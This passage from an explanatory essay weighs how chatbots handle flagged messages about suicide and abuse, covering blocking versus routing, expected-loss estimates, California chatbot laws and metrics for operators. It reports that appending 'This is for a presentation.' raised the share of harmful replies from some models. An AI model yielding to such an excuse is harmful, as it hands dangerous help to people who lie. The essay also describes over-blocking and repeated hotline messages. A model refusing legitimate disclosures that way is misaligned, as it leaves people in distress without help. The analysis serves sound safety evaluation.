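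Blocking suits messages like the last one. But at the upper cut-off of 0.63, more than a third of the blocked messages would be legitimate, so the refusal needs a way to report a mistake. Under OpenAI's safe-completion policy, a model should politely refuse when someone clearly states an intention to do harm, even if the information is harmless. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a method for making refusals more helpful by steering the model towards explaining them and suggesting constructive alternatives.

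### Lies, delays, privacy and stock messages

People who learn that survivors get gentler treatment may pretend to be survivors. In the test with the 30 harmful prompts, the researchers followed each one with "This is for a presentation." The share of harmful replies rose from 20% to 31% for GPT-5 and from 6% to 12% for Ash, though it fell slightly for GPT-5.2. The test had no neutral follow-up for comparison, so some of the increase might have come from simply asking again. Still, a model that gives more harmful replies after a typed excuse is easy to exploit.

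A safer rule is to let a claim of victimhood change the tone of the answer and who or what handles the message, but not what dangerous information the answer may contain. Someone who lies then gains very little in the police statement example, because an outline for reporting a rape is no use to a rapist. A liar gains more with stalking, because an abuser could use advice written for a victim. With the invented figures above, blocking all such claims would do the least harm only if more than 63% of them were false.

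Delay is less of an obstacle to routing than it seems. Routing would remain the best choice for some values of *p* until its fixed penalty rose from 0.5 to more than 13. Most companies can afford a slow check on a tenth of messages, and Ash's classifier runs alongside the chat model. But people can't read and answer thousands of conversations within seconds, so human reviewers should join while the conversation continues, without making the user wait.

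Privacy is a more serious objection. A system that recognises survivors and suicidal people may also keep a record of who they are, and an abusive partner who shares the device could see a banner. OpenAI reports some threats against other people to the police, but said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. That distinction is sensible. An automatic handler can help someone in distress without any employee reading the message, and the system can discard the label when the session ends.

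The most practical danger is that routing ends in a stock message. Suppose the handler sends everyone the same hotline number, and this harms legitimate users 80% as much as a block would. Routing then has the lowest expected loss only when *p* is between about 0.16 and 0.25. At *p* = 0.1, its expected loss is 15.9, compared with 10 for an ordinary answer. These figures are invented, but chatbots that keep repeating a number to people who have already declined it seem uncomfortably close to this case. Users could experience such a system as another refusal even if the company described it as layered and compassionate.

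### What California requires

California already requires one kind of response to a flagged message. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) think the definition probably also includes some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how its maker markets it.

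To offer a companion chatbot, an operator must have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol online and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

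The law seems to let an operator meet the referral rule either by showing a banner above a continuing conversation or by giving a phone number and having the chatbot stop replying. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made, but not how many were appropriate. Showing the hotline to everyone who was "drowning in work" would therefore raise an operator's reported total. As with school web filters, a company can get into trouble for missing a case but faces little legal risk for flagging too many.

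A second California bill would have required blocking. Under the amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), a chatbot would warn a user after a first credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others. After a second such statement within 72 hours, it would have to stop responding, except to send crisis resources, until a human moderator had reviewed the case. An earlier version set the pause at 20 minutes, but the amended one sets no deadline for the review.

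The bill's supporters argued that a pause can interrupt obsessive thinking and encourage people to seek human support, and for some people it might. But users would also learn from the first warning that mentioning suicide again will silence the chatbot, and someone with nobody else to talk to at 3 a.m. might stop mentioning it. The bill passed the Assembly, but its author cancelled its final Senate committee hearing in June 2026.

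California took a more graduated approach in Adam's Law, signed in September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), most duties begin in July 2027 and apply to operators that allow children to use their chatbots. When an operator concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent with a linked account, offer the child a quick, direct route to a crisis line, or do both. It may alert the parent only if that doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about the alert. The law also states that its restrictions do not stop a chatbot from giving children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying, which should discourage operators from blocking those subjects.

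Adam's Law also creates risks. In serious cases, operators must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which makes it harder to promise a frightened teenager that nobody will see them. Children's sessions must also end after an hour by default, so a child could reach the limit in the middle of a disclosure.

### What to measure

An operator that wants to know whether its system works for the people in these cases could measure:

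- The subgroup false-positive rate for each kind of legitimate message, including disclosures of abuse, clinicians' questions and security work, with separate figures for each language. If a filter flags none of 300 representative disclosures, the true rate is probably below 1%.
- Misses in a random sample of unflagged conversations. Finding none in 3,000 would suggest a rate below about 0.1%, which in Ash's case would still allow 19 misses among the conversations the judge didn't mark.
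- How often a correct flag leads to the wrong action, such as an error message for someone who is suicidal.
- How often flagged messages at each score turn out to be harmful, so that the operator can estimate *p*.
- The time until the user gets a useful reply, including the slowest cases and not only the average.
- Whether users got the help they wanted or contacted a service afterwards. Operators would have to ask them, with their consent, because logs can't show this.
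- How many users report a wrong flag, how many of those reports the operator accepts, and which layer was responsible.

The researcher interviewed by the Harvard Gazette wants an independent body to require companies to show how their products perform on agreed tests. To measure false positives, Slingshot could start by asking outside psychologists to read the 456 conversations that its classifier flagged but the audit did not check.
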